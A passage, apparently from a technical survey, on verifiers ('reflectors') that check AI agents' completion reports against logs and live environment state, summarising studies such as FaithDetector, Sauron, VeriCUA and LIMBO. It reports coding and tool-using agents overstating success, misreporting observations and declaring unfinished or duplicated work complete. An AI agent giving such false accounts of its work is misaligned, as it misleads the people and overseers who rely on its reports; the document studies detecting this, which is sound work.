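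Even with the principles, the programs were often too strict. On Terminal-Bench 4, they rejected 97% of the attempts that did nothing and 89% of the incomplete or damaged solutions that the official tests also rejected. But they accepted only 45% of the reference solutions, which are correct by definition, so a reflector with postconditions like these would send back more than half of the finished work.

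A checking program can be too strict because it contains a guessed answer. In one task, a worker has to find the positions of an unnamed feature in six protein sequences. Two coding agents without Veritas's additions wrote their own guesses into their programs, which then rejected the correct solution. Veritas's programs mainly checked the file format and whether each position held the amino acid cysteine, as in all the training examples. They accepted the correct solution, but they would also accept many wrong answers that list only cysteines. The test included no wrong attempts of this kind, so the good result on this task is little evidence that Veritas's programs avoid false acceptance.

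An agent can sometimes construct a test case with a known answer. Another task asks for a program that locates damage in a plate from ultrasonic signals. The environment contains a placeholder that always returns the centre of the plate. The ordinary coding agent tested solutions only on signals from the undamaged plate, where any position counted as acceptable, so the placeholder passed. With Veritas, the agent altered the signals to imitate damage at three chosen points and required an answer within 3 cm of each. The placeholder failed this test and the reference solution passed.

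Official tests more often have the opposite fault and accept work that is incomplete or wrong. When Zhang and colleagues audited 146 airline and banking tasks in tau2-bench, the tests for 33 of them accepted at least one attempt with a missing step or a slightly wrong value. On another 23, an agent that did nothing received full marks, because the correct response leaves the records unchanged and the tests check only the records. Advani's count of false successes in the airline domain relies on the benchmark's pass/fail results, so it may be too low.

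### Taste and unstated intent

Some requirements have no definite test. *EverydayBench* (Huang, Wang et al., 2026) contains 77 everyday requests, such as finding a studio to rent or planning a trip. At least three people worked on each request and divided it into criteria, 7.6 on average. The criteria include things the user would reasonably expect without saying so, such as advice on preparing for cold weather when moving from Florida to Minnesota. They exclude personal preferences that the user has not expressed.

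Huang and colleagues check arithmetic and file structure with code, and compare factual claims with the web pages that the agent cites. A language model scores quality, such as whether a recommendation weighs the user's trade-offs, from 1 to 5 using written descriptions of good and bad work. Two human annotators agreed fairly well on whether a page supported a claim (*κ* = 0.810) but less well on quality (0.642). The model agreed with them on quality (0.628) almost as well as they agreed with each other. A reflector may therefore judge quality about as consistently as a person does, but a person could still reasonably disagree with its verdict.

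Creative work is even harder to divide into conditions. *Task-State Governance* gives video editing, 3D modelling and freehand illustration as examples of work that does not fit its method.

Suppose the shop also asks the worker to send the customer of order 1182 a friendly apology. The reflector can confirm that the message went to the right address, named the order and gave the correct refund. It can also say whether the message seems friendly, but should label this as an opinion in the verdict. If the shop wanted to offer a discount but never said so, the reflector can't check for it.

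## Tracing the worker's claims to its log

Besides testing the postconditions, the reflector checks the worker's claims against the log. It splits the worker's report into individual claims, looks for the observation that should support each one, and marks the claim as supported, contradicted or without evidence.

### Order 1182, claim by claim

The worker's report on order 1182, "cancelled and refunded", contains two claims. The table adds a third, narrower one.

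| Claim | What the log contains | Mark |
|---|---|---|
| The worker cancelled order 1182 | No cancellation request | Without evidence |
| The customer has a refund of $245 | A request for $245 and the reply "accepted for processing" | Without evidence |
| The payment system accepted a refund request for $245 | The same request and reply | Supported |

The worker never made the third claim, but the reflector should write it down because it is the strongest claim the log supports and it gives the worker a reason not to send a second request.

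No observation in the log contradicts the report. The order record showed the order as open, but the worker read the record at the start and could have cancelled the order afterwards. An observation contradicts a claim only if it concerns the same thing at the relevant time. A reply of "declined" to the refund request would have contradicted the second claim.

The missing cancellation is still strong evidence against the first claim if the log is complete and the reflector has checked every tool call in it. Searching the log for the word "cancel" could miss a cancellation, because the worker might have used a general tool for editing records to set the order's status to "void".

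### False claims in real work reports

Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, compared reports with logs using SWE-chat, a collection of conversations between developers and coding agents working on public software projects. They first looked at cases in which a developer challenged a claim and the agent then admitted it was wrong or unsupported. For each claim, they noted whether the records contradicted it or only failed to support it, since an unsupported claim may still be true.

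They collected 395 such claims and could not settle 56 of them, because the records did not establish the state of the work. They sorted the other 339 into four types:

| Type of claim | Number | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overstated success | 235 | 69.3% | "All changes are in place", although part of the page still had its old text fields |
| Misreported observation | 45 | 13.3% | 14 pending to-do items, although the directory listing showed 10 |
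| Faulty technical explanation | 42 | 12.4% | A guess about why an audio player was silent, stated as fact |
| Evidence about the wrong thing | 28 | 8.3% | A new version reported as healthy on the basis of a check of the old one |

The shares add up to more than 100% because some claims belong to two types. They cover only false claims that a developer noticed and the agent admitted. Developers may notice overstated success more easily than a faulty explanation, so the true share of overstated success could be lower.

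In one case of overstated success, a developer wanted an agent to update a pull request, which is a proposed change to a shared project. The agent merged the changes, passed 225 tests, pushed the result to the project's server and reported "Done". These steps all succeeded, but the pull request was linked to a contributor's own copy of the project and the agent had pushed to the main copy, so the pull request had not changed. A reflector that only looked for a successful push would have marked the claim as supported. To catch the error, it would have had to compare the destination of the push with the one the pull request required.

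Yang and colleagues annotated a separate random sample of 435 reports to find out how common false claims are. They found at least one false or unsupported claim in 162 reports (37%) and three or more in 57 (13%).

They also built a detector, FaithDetector, which runs on GPT-6 Astra. It receives a report and the log up to that point, picks out the claims it can check, and compares each with the records, using the types of false claim as a guide. For comparison, they gave the same model the same material and asked only, "Can you find any unfaithful claims in the report?" On 2,356 claims from 409 reports, FaithDetector caught 87% of the false or unsupported claims, compared with 60% for the single question. Of the claims FaithDetector flagged, 91% were false or unsupported, compared with 79% for the single question.

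These results look much better than those of Advani's transcript judges, which were barely better than chance, but the tasks differ. Advani's judges judged whether the worker had completed its task, while FaithDetector judged only whether the log supported each claim. The right answers came from human annotators who read the same logs, so FaithDetector's score measures how well it agreed with them, not how often the claims it passed were true of the environment. The score also leaves out claims that the annotators could not settle.

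One of FaithDetector's false alarms shows how hard it is to decide how much evidence to require. An agent reported that installing some packages had created a "lock file", which lists their exact versions. The log showed that the file did not exist beforehand and that the installation succeeded. The annotators accepted the claim because such an installation normally creates the file, but FaithDetector flagged it because the agent had not looked at the file afterwards. A reflector that requires direct observation of every routine effect will reject a lot of finished work.

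### How Sauron checks a claim

A reflector can also make mistakes about the log, for example by misquoting a figure or citing an entry that does not prove its point. Sanayei, Dumitru and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence-First Agentic Verification*, designed a verifier called Sauron that checks its own claims before it relies on them. Sauron receives the user's request, the worker's final answer, the log, the final state of the environment, and a list of criteria that people have written in advance. It then works through six steps:

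1. A small model groups criteria that probably need the same evidence and writes a short overview of the run. The overview suggests where to look but does not count as evidence.
2. An *investigator*, one for each group, searches the log and the final state. Neither is in its context. It sends queries that return a limited amount of text, such as up to 20 search results or one log entry with summaries of its neighbours.
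3. The investigator submits each finding as an "evidence atom" *a* = (*x*, *t*, ℓ), where *x* is the claim, *t* is the type of evidence and ℓ is its location in the log or the state.
4. An *evidence verifier* fetches the material at ℓ and rejects the atom if there is none. If the claim is exact, such as a stored value or the order of two events, a program checks it mechanically.
5. Claims that need interpretation go to a *faithfulness checker*. This is a separate call to a model that sees only *x* and the material at ℓ, and must say whether the material fully supports the claim. It does not see the investigator's reasoning, which might bias it.
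6. The investigator proposes a verdict of "met" or "unmet" for each criterion and cites its verified atoms. A *finalizer* accepts the verdict only if those atoms support it.

The investigator learns why an atom or verdict failed and can try again. If its budget runs out, any undecided criterion counts as "unmet", with a marker for missing evidence. A reflector needs this marker to tell a proven failure from a search that found nothing.

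In Sanayei and colleagues' main example, a personal assistant has updated a report on a user's February spending. One criterion requires the Amazon total in the report to match the account data the assistant retrieved. The investigator finds $1,147 in the saved report and $1,832.48 in the log, so the criterion is unmet.

On order 1182, the investigator might submit the claim "the customer has a refund of $245" and cite the payment system's reply. The faithfulness checker would receive only this claim and the words "accepted for processing", and should reject the claim. The narrower claim that the payment system accepted the request would pass, but would not support a verdict of "met". For the cancellation, a program can check every recorded call and confirm that none used the cancellation tool. Sauron does not accept an empty search result as proof of absence, or the absence of one named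 tool as proof that the worker did nothing similar by other means.

#### Results with planted faults

Sanayei and colleagues tested Sauron on altered recordings of a personal-assistant agent's runs. They made 637 pairs, each with a faulty version and a clean control, and used 13 kinds of fault. For example, they deleted a successful tool call from the log, added a claim about something the agent had never done, or removed a value from the final state that a tool had reported. The table compares Sauron with Gandalf, an agent that can inspect the environment, and Autorubric, a judge that only reads. All three ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

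| Verifier | Faults detected | Clean controls flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Sauron | 97% | 2% |
| Autorubric with the full log | 84% | 13% |
| Gandalf with the full log | 74% | 7% |
| Gandalf without the log | 52% | 43% |

Having the log was therefore not enough. The differences were largest when the log and the final state disagreed. When a value a tool had reported was missing from the state, Sauron separated every faulty version from its control, while the other two, even with the full log, flagged the clean controls more often than the faulty versions.

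Sauron would probably score below 97% in ordinary use, because each test had it check a single criterion written for the planted fault. A reflector that derives its own postconditions may not produce one that covers the fault. Sanayei and colleagues also caution that edited records do not show how Sauron would perform against a worker trained to exploit it.

A second test used 2,586 criteria from 100 unaltered runs, with verdicts by human annotators. The measure was F1, which combines precision *P* (the share of "unmet" verdicts that are correct) with recall *R* (the share of unmet criteria that the verifier finds):

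F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*)

Sauron scored 0.96, and Gandalf, without the log, scored 0.92. Sauron disagreed with the annotators on 65 criteria, and on 48 of these it read the criterion more strictly than they did. For instance, it rejected the billing date "May 22" because the criterion included the year. Only three disagreements were about what the evidence showed. Most of the errors that remained with careful tracing came from interpreting the criteria.

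#### Removing the log or the claim checks

Sanayei and colleagues removed or replaced parts of Sauron one at a time and ran each version on 860 criteria to see which parts matter.

| Version | Change in F1 | Cost relative to full Sauron |
|---|---|---|
| No access to the log | −0.15 | 1.00 |
| Whole log in the investigator's context | +0.01 | 3.03 |
| No claim checks of either kind | −0.03 | 0.60 |
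| No faithfulness checker | −0.03 | 0.66 |
| Faithfulness checker also handles exact claims | 0.00 | 1.01 |

Removing the log hurt performance the most, but 354 of the 860 criteria came from the altered runs and their controls, where many faults are visible only in the log. The drop would probably be smaller on ordinary work, as Gandalf's score of 0.92 without the log suggests.

The claim checks make a smaller difference, raising F1 from 0.93 to 0.96 while adding about two-thirds to the cost. All of the gain comes from the faithfulness checker. A strong investigator seems to misstate its evidence only occasionally. The checks may still be worth the added cost where a false acceptance would have serious consequences, and they also record the evidence behind each verdict.

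### Finding errors anywhere in a log

Searching a whole log for errors of any kind is harder. In 2025, Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues published TRAIL, a benchmark of 148 logs from agents that did research or repaired software. Experts marked 841 errors in the logs and assigned each to one of 21 categories. A judge has to find each error, give its location and name its category. *What is Your Agent's GPA?* (Jia, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports that the best model at the time scored only 11%, and attributes this to the length of the logs and the difficulty of doing all three things at once.

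Jia and colleagues ran TRAIL's judge on Claude Sonnet 4 and counted finding and locating errors separately. The judge found 55% of the 281 errors in their test set and located 49%, so the score above does not mean that models overlooked 89% of the errors.

Jia and colleagues split the work among six specialised judges, one of which, the Logical Consistency judge, traces claims. Its top score requires every statement to be "directly supported by and traceable to previous data, instructions, or content". Its instructions include an example of an agent that planned to search for a statistic about women in computer science, but instead wrote that it recalled the figures and based its final answer on them. The figures may be right, but no observation in the log supports them.

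The Logical Consistency judge found 83% of the errors it was meant to catch, including 95% of the serious ones but only 59% of the minor ones. Together the six judges found 95% of the errors in the test set and located 86%. These figures depend on people deciding whether a judge had found an error. A stricter automated grader lowered the share found by the judge that checks tool calls from 97% to 79%. Many of the judges' flags also matched no marked error. The share that did match ranged from 37% to 88%, although some of the unmatched flags pointed to real errors that TRAIL's experts had missed.

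Newer models do better on TRAIL, but mainly on the research tasks. Sanayei and colleagues measured the average share of each log's errors that a verifier both located and put in the right category. With GPT-5.6 Sol, TRAIL's own judge scored 22% on the research tasks and 4% on the software tasks, while Sauron scored 44% and 10%. A reflector's job is easier in that it can start from a specific claim and does not have to name a category. But Sauron located only 43% of the marked errors in the software logs, so a reflector should not treat a general search that finds nothing as evidence that the run was sound.

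### What a log cannot show

A reflector that read the log perfectly would still miss some false claims. The log ends with the worker's last observation, so it cannot show, for example, that a bank later declined a refund. An observation can also be wrong when the worker receives it. In one of the planted faults, a tool reported a value that the final state did not contain. The worker's claim agreed with the log, so a reflector could find the error only by checking the final state.

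The log may also omit the important part of an observation. In one of Yang and colleagues' cases, an agent ran a program that checks code for errors and kept only the output lines that contained the word "Checked". This left "Checked 236 files in 144ms. No fixes applied." The agent reported "All clean". A later check found a formatting error and showed that the program can print this summary line even when it has found problems. The filter in the logged command was a warning sign, so a reflector should read the command as well as its output.

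Finally, the worker may have written the evidence itself. Suppose the worker adds "refund confirmed" to the notes on order 1182 and later reads the notes back. The log now contains an observation that matches the claim, and a faithfulness checker given only the claim and the note might accept the claim. The reflector has to find out who wrote the note, and give more weight to a reply from the payment system than to text from the worker. Sanayei and colleagues warn that text written by the worker can still mislead the parts of Sauron that rely on a model. Labels can also mislead, whoever wrote them. In one run, Sauron accepted a milestone called "LLC filed" in a planning table as support for a claim about filing company papers, but the human annotators did not.

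### When the checker sees only part of the log

Even if the full log exists, a reflector may receive a shortened version. Sheshanarayana and Goli (2026), in *Do Verifier Judgments Survive Abstraction?*, measured the effect of this by keeping each run fixed and changing only what the judge could see. They used 2,203 cases from four benchmarks, some about the quality of an agent's work and others about its safety. They hid part of the log in three ways:

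- *Macro abstraction* replaces several tool calls and their outputs with a single higher-level action.
- *Delegation* presents part of the run as the work of another agent and hides the details.
- *Compaction* replaces the earlier part of the log with a marker and keeps the recent part, including the last tool call and its result.

Across seven models, judges gave a wrong verdict or none under macro abstraction in 31.0% of the cases they had decided correctly with the full log. The figure was 30.9% under delegation and 20.3% under compaction.

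A wrong verdict can lead a reflector to accept unfinished work, whereas a report of too little evidence gives it a reason to re-query the environment. The more common outcome depended on the judge's instructions. The table's second and third columns cover macro abstraction. The last column covers all three ways of hiding the log, on the two benchmarks where a verdict amounts to acceptance or rejection.

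| Judge's instructions | Wrong verdict | No verdict | Correct rejections that became acceptances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give a verdict directly | 15.8% | 0.7% | 41.3% |
| First decide whether the evidence is sufficient | 10.6% | 24.0% | 29.4% |
| Request the hidden part if necessary | 17.5% | 7.5% | 26.2% |
| Review an earlier verdict and its evidence | 9.4% | 39.9% | 24.8% |

When part of the evidence was hidden, the direct judge changed 41.3% of its correct rejections to acceptances but only 6.6% of its correct acceptances to rejections. It often treated a run as sound once the evidence of a fault was gone. Asking first whether the evidence was sufficient reduced this error but did not eliminate it. Judges that could request the hidden evidence did so in only 37% of cases.

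These figures don't cover cases that a judge had already got wrong with the full log, and there were many. Gemini 3.7 Flash, judging directly, had a balanced accuracy of only 57% on one of the safety benchmarks, where guessing would give 50%. Sheshanarayana and Goli replaced the hidden history with a plain marker, so their compaction results also don't cover the common situation where a harness like Codex replaces it with a written summary. A summary could preserve useful evidence or repeat a false claim as though it were an observation.

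Giving the judges the hidden part of the log restored 85.5% of the lost verdicts. In a smaller experiment with two models and two benchmarks, Sheshanarayana and Goli varied how much of the hidden part the judges saw. Asking the judges again with the same partial log recovered 23–33% of the lost verdicts, so some of the losses came from inconsistent judging rather than missing evidence. Adding the names of the hidden actions and tools raised this to 34–54%, and adding their full contents raised it to 74–83%. On order 1182, a list of tool names would show that the worker had called the refund tool, but only the full entry contains the reply "accepted for processing".

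## Querying the environment again

The log on order 1182 ends with the payment system's reply, "accepted for processing". By querying the environment again after that reply, the reflector can check the state that the shop and the customer will be left with, regardless of how the worker reached it.

### Two queries for order 1182

The first query retrieves the order record. Its status is "open", so the first postcondition fails. This also means no colleague has cancelled the order by hand.

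The second query lists the refunds for the order and returns one, for $245 to the customer's card, with the status "pending". The reflector can now confirm that there is only one refund and that the amount and the card are right. It cannot yet confirm that the money will arrive, since the bank may decline the transfer tonight.

A good verdict would be: "The task is incomplete. Order 1182 is still open. One refund of $245 is pending, so do not send another. Check again after the bank's settlement period."

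### How much live access improves the verdict

The verifier in *Agentic Reward Modeling* queries the environment only as a last resort. It starts with the task, the final screenshot and a summary of the worker's actions that leaves out the worker's plans. If these are inconclusive, it looks at earlier screenshots. If those are inconclusive too, it operates the computer itself.

In the "Do Not Disturb" case, the notification panel had closed when the worker tried to click the switch, so no screenshot showed the result and the case reached this last stage. The verifier first opened the wrong menu, then found the right panel and saw that the switch was still off.

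The paper compares this verifier with six judges that only read the worker's screenshots or action history, all running on Claude Sonnet 4.5. The worker used the same model. On 361 desktop tasks, the verifier's verdicts matched the human labels 92.9% of the time, compared with 73.8% to 84.7% for the six judges. One judge made few false acceptances (92.6% of the runs it accepted were complete, against 94.0% for the verifier), but it rejected 23% of the completed runs, while the verifier rejected about 5%.

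Most of this advantage seems to come from live access. Without the tools for interacting with the environment, the verifier's accuracy fell from 83.1% to 78.5%, about the same as the best reading judge's 78.1%. These figures are lower than those above because they use the benchmark's official tests, which reject some correct work. Live access also lengthened the check from an average of 6.4 steps to 17.4.

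A verifier that queries the environment only as a last resort can stop checking too early if a screenshot is convincing. If the worker's last screenshot of order 1182 showed the word "cancelled", this verifier might never open the order record. On the desktop tasks, however, accuracy fell to 80.8% when the verifier could choose its own sequence of checks instead of following the fixed one.

*VeriCUA* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested a newer verifier that inspects the machine before listing the task's requirements. It then checks each requirement through the screen, the files or the applications' databases, and abstains if the evidence does not settle whether the task is complete. The table compares it with a judge that only reads, and counts abstentions as rejections. Both ran on Gemini 3 Flash.

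| Benchmark | Accuracy, reading judge | Accuracy, VeriCUA | Failed runs accepted, reading judge | Failed runs accepted, VeriCUA | Runs VeriCUA decided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AndroidWorld (phone) | 78.4% | 90.5% | 15.4% | 7.7% | 82% |
| OSWorld (desktop) | 73.4% | 79.5% | 27.9% | 13.9% | 78% |
| ScienceBoard (scientific software) | 71.6% | 86.4% | 24.8% | 5.4% | 70% |

VeriCUA rejected about 80% of the workers' false reports of completion. But on OSWorld it also rejected more of the completed runs than the reading judge did, accepting 71% of them compared with the judge's 75%.

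Sun and colleagues also tested a verifier that queries the live machine with a program written without first looking at the environment. This program accepted 17–26% of failed runs, about as many as the reading judge. Such a program can query the wrong place, such as a folder that the application does not use. A reflector therefore needs to locate the relevant record before it can rely on a query. On the phone benchmark, VeriCUA had full administrator access and could read every record that the official test could read, an advantage many reflectors would lack.

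### Questions a transcript can settle

Checking a worker's report requires the stored state for some questions and the history for others. *Evaluating Open-Weight E-Commerce Agents with Environment-Grounded Verification* (Shah and Sáez de Ocáriz Borde, 2026) sorts ten such questions by the evidence they require. In its simulated shop, a language model plays a customer who wants a particular set of products, and the agent searches a catalogue and fills the cart. The table shows six of the questions. In it, "stored state" means the transcript, the list of products the customer wanted, the catalogue and a record of how the conversation ended.

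| Question | Final cart | Transcript | Stored state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the cart match what the customer wanted? | Yes | No | Yes |
| Did the agent miss an item or buy too much? | Yes | No | Yes |
| Did the agent make the change it claimed? | No | Yes | Yes |
| Are the prices and stock levels it quoted correct? | No | No | Yes |
| Does the catalogue support its product descriptions? | No | No | Yes, with a model's judgment |
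| Did its searches find what the customer had asked for so far? | No | No | No |

The transcript is enough to answer only one of the ten questions, while the stored state is enough for seven and the simulator's full record for all ten. The last question in the table requires the full record because the answer depends on when the customer was due to mention each product.

The transcript is conclusive only about whether the agent took an action it claimed to have taken. A customer asked an agent running on Qwen3-30B for a cap and a beanie, and the agent replied that it had added both, but the transcript contained no matching call before that reply. The agent made calls to add items later, so checking only the final cart could have missed the false claim.

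In another conversation, the cart was correct, but the agent had described some licorice as "slightly crunchy" when the catalogue called it chewy. A reflector that checked only the cart would have accepted a report with a false statement.

The table describes what each kind of evidence permits, not how often a judge would be right. It also understates what the transcript can show on the first two questions. The researchers supplied the list of wanted products with the final cart but not with the transcript. With that list, a reader could often work out the cart from the recorded tool results. Their evaluator does this by replaying every successful change in order. This works because each trial starts with an empty cart and the record includes every change to it. In a real shop, others besides the worker can change an order, so the reflector has to read the order directly.

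### Sharing the worker's tools

A reflector with the same tools as the worker can repeat any reading the worker took. If the result differs, either the environment has changed or the tool is unreliable. Sharing tools also makes the reflector easier to set up, since it needs no special access.

*Agentic Reward Modeling* gives its verifier the same computer actions as the worker, plus the ability to run shell commands and Python. The researchers removed these tools in turn and measured how well the verifier's judgments agreed with the official tests.

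| Verifier's access to the environment | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Worker's actions, shell and Python | 83.1% |
| Worker's actions only | 82.0% |
| Shell and Python only | 79.4% |
| None | 78.5% |

On these desktop tasks, the worker's own actions provided most of the benefit. Extra tools can matter more when the screen does not show the stored result. On AndroidWorld, Sun and colleagues compared a verifier that inspected only the screen with one that could also read files and databases. The one with file and database access decided more cases without accepting more failed runs, and each additional correct decision was based on a stored file or record.

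A reflector with the same tools as the worker also has the same gaps in what it can check. *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026) introduces a test environment called LIMBO, whose six simulated services have limits like those of real ones. On one social network, the list of published posts is 180 seconds out of date. If the worker publishes a post there and the reflector checks the list a minute later, the post will seem to be missing. Another network has no such list, so neither agent can check at all.

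A reflector may avoid the problem by using a different tool from the worker's. LIMBO's ticket service has a search function that is 120 seconds behind and a list of recent tickets that is always current. If the worker's search missed a new ticket because of this delay, the reflector will find it by opening the list but not by repeating the search right away. VeriCUA checks each requirement in more than one way where it can. It treats a failed search for a file as weak evidence, and marks a requirement as unmet only if two separate checks contradict it.

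Suppose the worker cancels order 1182, but its tool for reading orders uses a copy of the database that updates every hour. A reflector using the same tool would see "open" for up to an hour after the cancellation. It would need a tool that reads the main database, or at least a timestamp on the copy.

### Checking without changing anything

Most workers' tools can change the environment as well as read it. A reflector with the cancellation tool could find out whether order 1182 was still open by trying to cancel it. If the attempt succeeded, the order record would then match the worker's false report that the order was cancelled.

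*Verify-Gated Completion as Admission Control in a Governed Multi-Agent Runtime* (2026) argues on similar grounds that a verifier should only read. If it silently repairs a failed result and then records a success, the record no longer shows whether the worker's result was sound. The repaired result also lacks an independent check, because the verifier is judging its own work. The paper's read-only rule and the one for StateAct's finish gate both follow from this design argument.

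*Agentic Reward Modeling* compares a verifier whose actions are restricted with one whose actions are not. Each verifier judged every run several times on the same machine and took the majority verdict. In the restricted version, the researchers told the verifier not to change anything relevant and had a language model screen its actions. The unrestricted version was only slightly less accurate, which suggests that it rarely altered important evidence even though it could.

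That result comes from benchmark tasks on virtual machines, where an accidental change does little harm. It is weak evidence of how much damage one mistaken refund could do in a real shop. The paper recommends a sandbox with limited permissions.

A verifier can fail to follow an instruction, so Sun and colleagues enforce the restriction in software. VeriCUA can use only the reading operations on a fixed list, and the harness rejects arguments that could run other commands. The harness also computes a digest, a short fingerprint, of the stored data before and after the check to detect changes. On the phone benchmark, the verifier works on a saved copy of the final state, so the researchers can repeat a check from the same starting point. These safeguards were part of VeriCUA's normal setup, so the accuracy figures do not show how much each contributed.

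Even reading can disturb the environment. On the phone, reading the clipboard disturbs the screen, so VeriCUA reads it last. Querying a saved copy avoids most such problems, but the copy receives no updates from outside, so a copy of the shop's records made while the refund was pending would always show it as pending.

Strictly read-only access would also rule out some useful checks. Luo and colleagues count running a finished program on a concrete input as verification, and a program may write files as it runs. The reviewer in *Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses* (2026) may write and run throwaway tests in a temporary folder, but its prompt prohibits editing, moving or regenerating the worker's files, since doing so would invalidate the verdict. For a shop, the equivalent would be a test account with its own orders, though a test order cannot show whether order 1182 is cancelled.

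### When a correct reading misleads

A query can report the present state accurately and still lead to a wrong verdict, because the state may be about to change.

#### Repairs that hold for a moment

In *Incident-Arena*, Fu, Drabla and colleagues (2026) tested agents on repairing faults in running business applications. As a stress test, they altered one task so that no repair could last, because a process outside the agent's reach restored a database fault about once a second. In 11 of 17 runs, the agent reported that it had fixed the fault. Each time, it had tested the database with a write, which succeeded because it fell in the brief interval before the fault returned. On the unaltered task, the agent repaired the fault and reported it correctly in all 17 runs.

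Fu and colleagues designed this experiment to find out whether a false report could fool their verifier, which rejected all 11 false reports. They present the result as evidence about the verifier. The experiment used a single agent configuration on one artificial task, so it does not show how often agents make this mistake. But it does show how a live test can produce a false success, and a reflector that ran the same test once could make the same error.

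Repeating the test helps if the repetitions are far enough apart. Suppose a broken service passes a test at a random moment with probability *q*. If the results are independent, it passes all *k* tests with probability *q*ᵏ. With *q* = 0.5, one test misses the fault half the time, while five tests miss it about 3% of the time. Five tests within the same half-second would miss it almost as often as one test.

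After the agent has stopped, Incident-Arena's verifier sends the application normal traffic for 180 seconds and measures errors and delays. It then checks whether the repair still works after the service restarts or whatever triggered the fault happens again. It also checks that the agent has not damaged protected data or made changes it was not allowed to make.

In the main experiment, the applications performed acceptably under traffic in 2,129 of 3,000 runs, but 990 of these runs failed the second, additional group of checks. Some of the 990 failed because the agent had made a forbidden change, so the figure does not measure durability alone. Fu and colleagues separately counted 782 failures in which the repair was in place when the agent declared success but did not survive a restart or the next trigger.

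Timing can also cause the opposite error. In some runs the agent had made the right repair, but a backlog of work was still clearing when the agent reported. A reflector that queried at that moment could reject the repair because the backlog had not yet cleared.

#### Effects still on their way

A request that times out is especially hard to check because it may have failed, it may have succeeded with only the reply lost, or it may still be in progress. Suppose the refund request on order 1182 had timed out and the reflector then correctly found no refund. If the reflector asked the worker to try again while the first request was still in progress, both could go through and the customer would receive $490.

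Li proves that queries alone cannot remove this risk. A request that times out at time *t*₀ may never take effect, or it may take effect later, at *t*₀ + δ. Queries may also lag behind the true state by a time λ. Until the effect becomes visible, every query gives the same answer in both cases.

An agent that always completes the task in the first case must eventually send the request again. Suppose it always finishes within a time *T*. If δ > *T* + λ, the agent has seen the same evidence in the second case, so it sends the request again there too, and the original request then produces a duplicate. The proof covers any policy based only on observations, so the same limit applies to a reflector that queries the same service.

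In LIMBO, Li tested how agents handle such failures when told to perform each action exactly once. Six leading models checked whether the action had gone through before they retried. They produced duplicates in 0.5% of runs when the action had succeeded and only the reply was lost, but in 56% when the request was still in progress. All 123 agents that waited at least a minute before retrying produced a duplicate, and almost all had allowed only for the delay in the listing.

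Agents can make more mistakes when they can query the environment than when they have no way to check. In LIMBO, they produced duplicates in 13% of runs when services gave them no way to read back a change, and in 28–31% of runs for similar actions that they could read back. When they couldn't query, they usually asked a human operator. LIMBO's simulated operator knew what had really happened, so asking may help less in practice.

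The proof allows two solutions. If the service guarantees that every request finishes within a time Δ, the agent can wait until *t*₀ + Δ + λ and then query. Alternatively, the agent can attach an idempotency key, an identifier that tells the service to carry out a request at most once, however many times it arrives. Li tested both solutions on requests that were still in progress. In this table, success means that every required action took effect exactly once.

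| Policy | Success, delay always 90 seconds | Success, delay from 40 seconds to 2 hours | Average time per task with the varying delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's usual behaviour | 39% | 34% | 2.8 min |
| Wait 60 seconds before checking | 43% | 42% | 2.9 min |
| Wait 5 minutes | 99% | 67% | 6.1 min |
| Wait 1 hour | not tested | 84% | 49.9 min |
| Keys on every action, attached automatically | 93% | 94% | 1.5 min |

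Waiting works if the maximum delay is short and known. Otherwise keys work better, but the service has to support them. Checking before each retry, as Mansoor and colleagues proposed, did not help here. With no wait beyond the listing's documented delay, it succeeded in only 38% of runs with the fixed delay.

These experiments had no separate reflector, but one would help find duplicates after they occur. LIMBO sometimes delivers a request twice and returns a single success message to the agent. The leading models produced duplicates in 74% of these runs, since nothing prompted them to check. Across all runs with a duplicate, 90% of agents reported the task as complete. A reflector that counted the refunds on an order could catch such a report, but only after the second refund had been issued.

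Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution*, offer a stricter rule for deciding when a task is complete. They write the goal as

*G*(*s*) = ⋀ᵢ (*x*ᵢ(*s*) = *g*ᵢ)

where *x*ᵢ(*s*) is the number of times that effect *i* exists in state *s*, and *g*ᵢ is the required number, either 0 or 1. The agent keeps a list of all states that fit the evidence so far. It may certify the task as complete only if the goal holds in every one of them and will still hold after all requests already accepted have taken effect. If a request might take effect at some unknown time, the agent cannot certify completion and must leave the task unresolved or hand it to a person.

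For the pending refund on order 1182, the list contains at least two possibilities: the bank pays the refund or declines it. The goal fails if the bank declines, so the reflector cannot yet certify the refund. If the bank always settles refunds within five days, the reflector can query again after five days and give a definite answer.

Zhu and colleagues tested the approach in simulation, using two small language models. A safety check blocked dangerous actions throughout. The models reached certified completion in 9 of 58 cases without advice, and in 30 when a planning program recommended the next action. The planner had complete information about how the simulated services might behave, which no real reflector would have. Simple fixed rules may also be enough, since the planner and three simpler strategies each certified 28 of 37 cases in a separate test without language models.

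Under the strict rule, a reflector can reject work that is complete. In one of the 37 cases, the required effect had occurred, but the service offered no query that could prove it. A person who took over that case would need to confirm the effect another way, such as by calling the provider.

#### Probes that produce their own answer

A check can also mislead because of its own design. Zhu and Chang (2026), in *A Verifier Can Leak the Answer*, found this in a system for locating faults in a simulated stock-management agent that is not a language model. They planted faults in the agent's components and compared two algorithms for finding them. Both algorithms gave identical results in all 12 test cases.

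Each probe altered one component, and the rule for interpreting the response concerned that same component. Together they identified the planted fault before either algorithm ran, so the algorithms had nothing left to decide. Removing one explicit clue did not solve the problem, because the probes still revealed the fault in all nine cases that Zhu and Chang audited.

A reflector could type "$245" into a refund form and then mistake the amount on the screen for evidence of a refund. It should consider whether the probe would have shown the same thing if the worker had done nothing. If so, the probe is worthless as a test of completion.

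Zhu and Chang mention that a probe may alter what it measures, but do not test this. They propose that developers record whether each probe only observes, actively gathers information or intervenes. They did test a rule for withholding judgment unless there are enough observations from both a normal run and the run under examination. The rule excluded 18 of 72 combinations of component and operating condition. It raised no stable false alarm on the 20 components it could assess, but with so few components the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 14%. The rule has not yet been tested on agents that use language models, where it would be harder to say how much evidence is enough.

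## Keeping the reflector separate from the worker

A reflector can have full access to the environment and still end up repeating the worker's answer. On order 1182 it might start from the report "cancelled and refunded", find the pending refund, and pass the task without opening the order record. Designers try to prevent this by separating the reflector from the worker, which can mean three different things:

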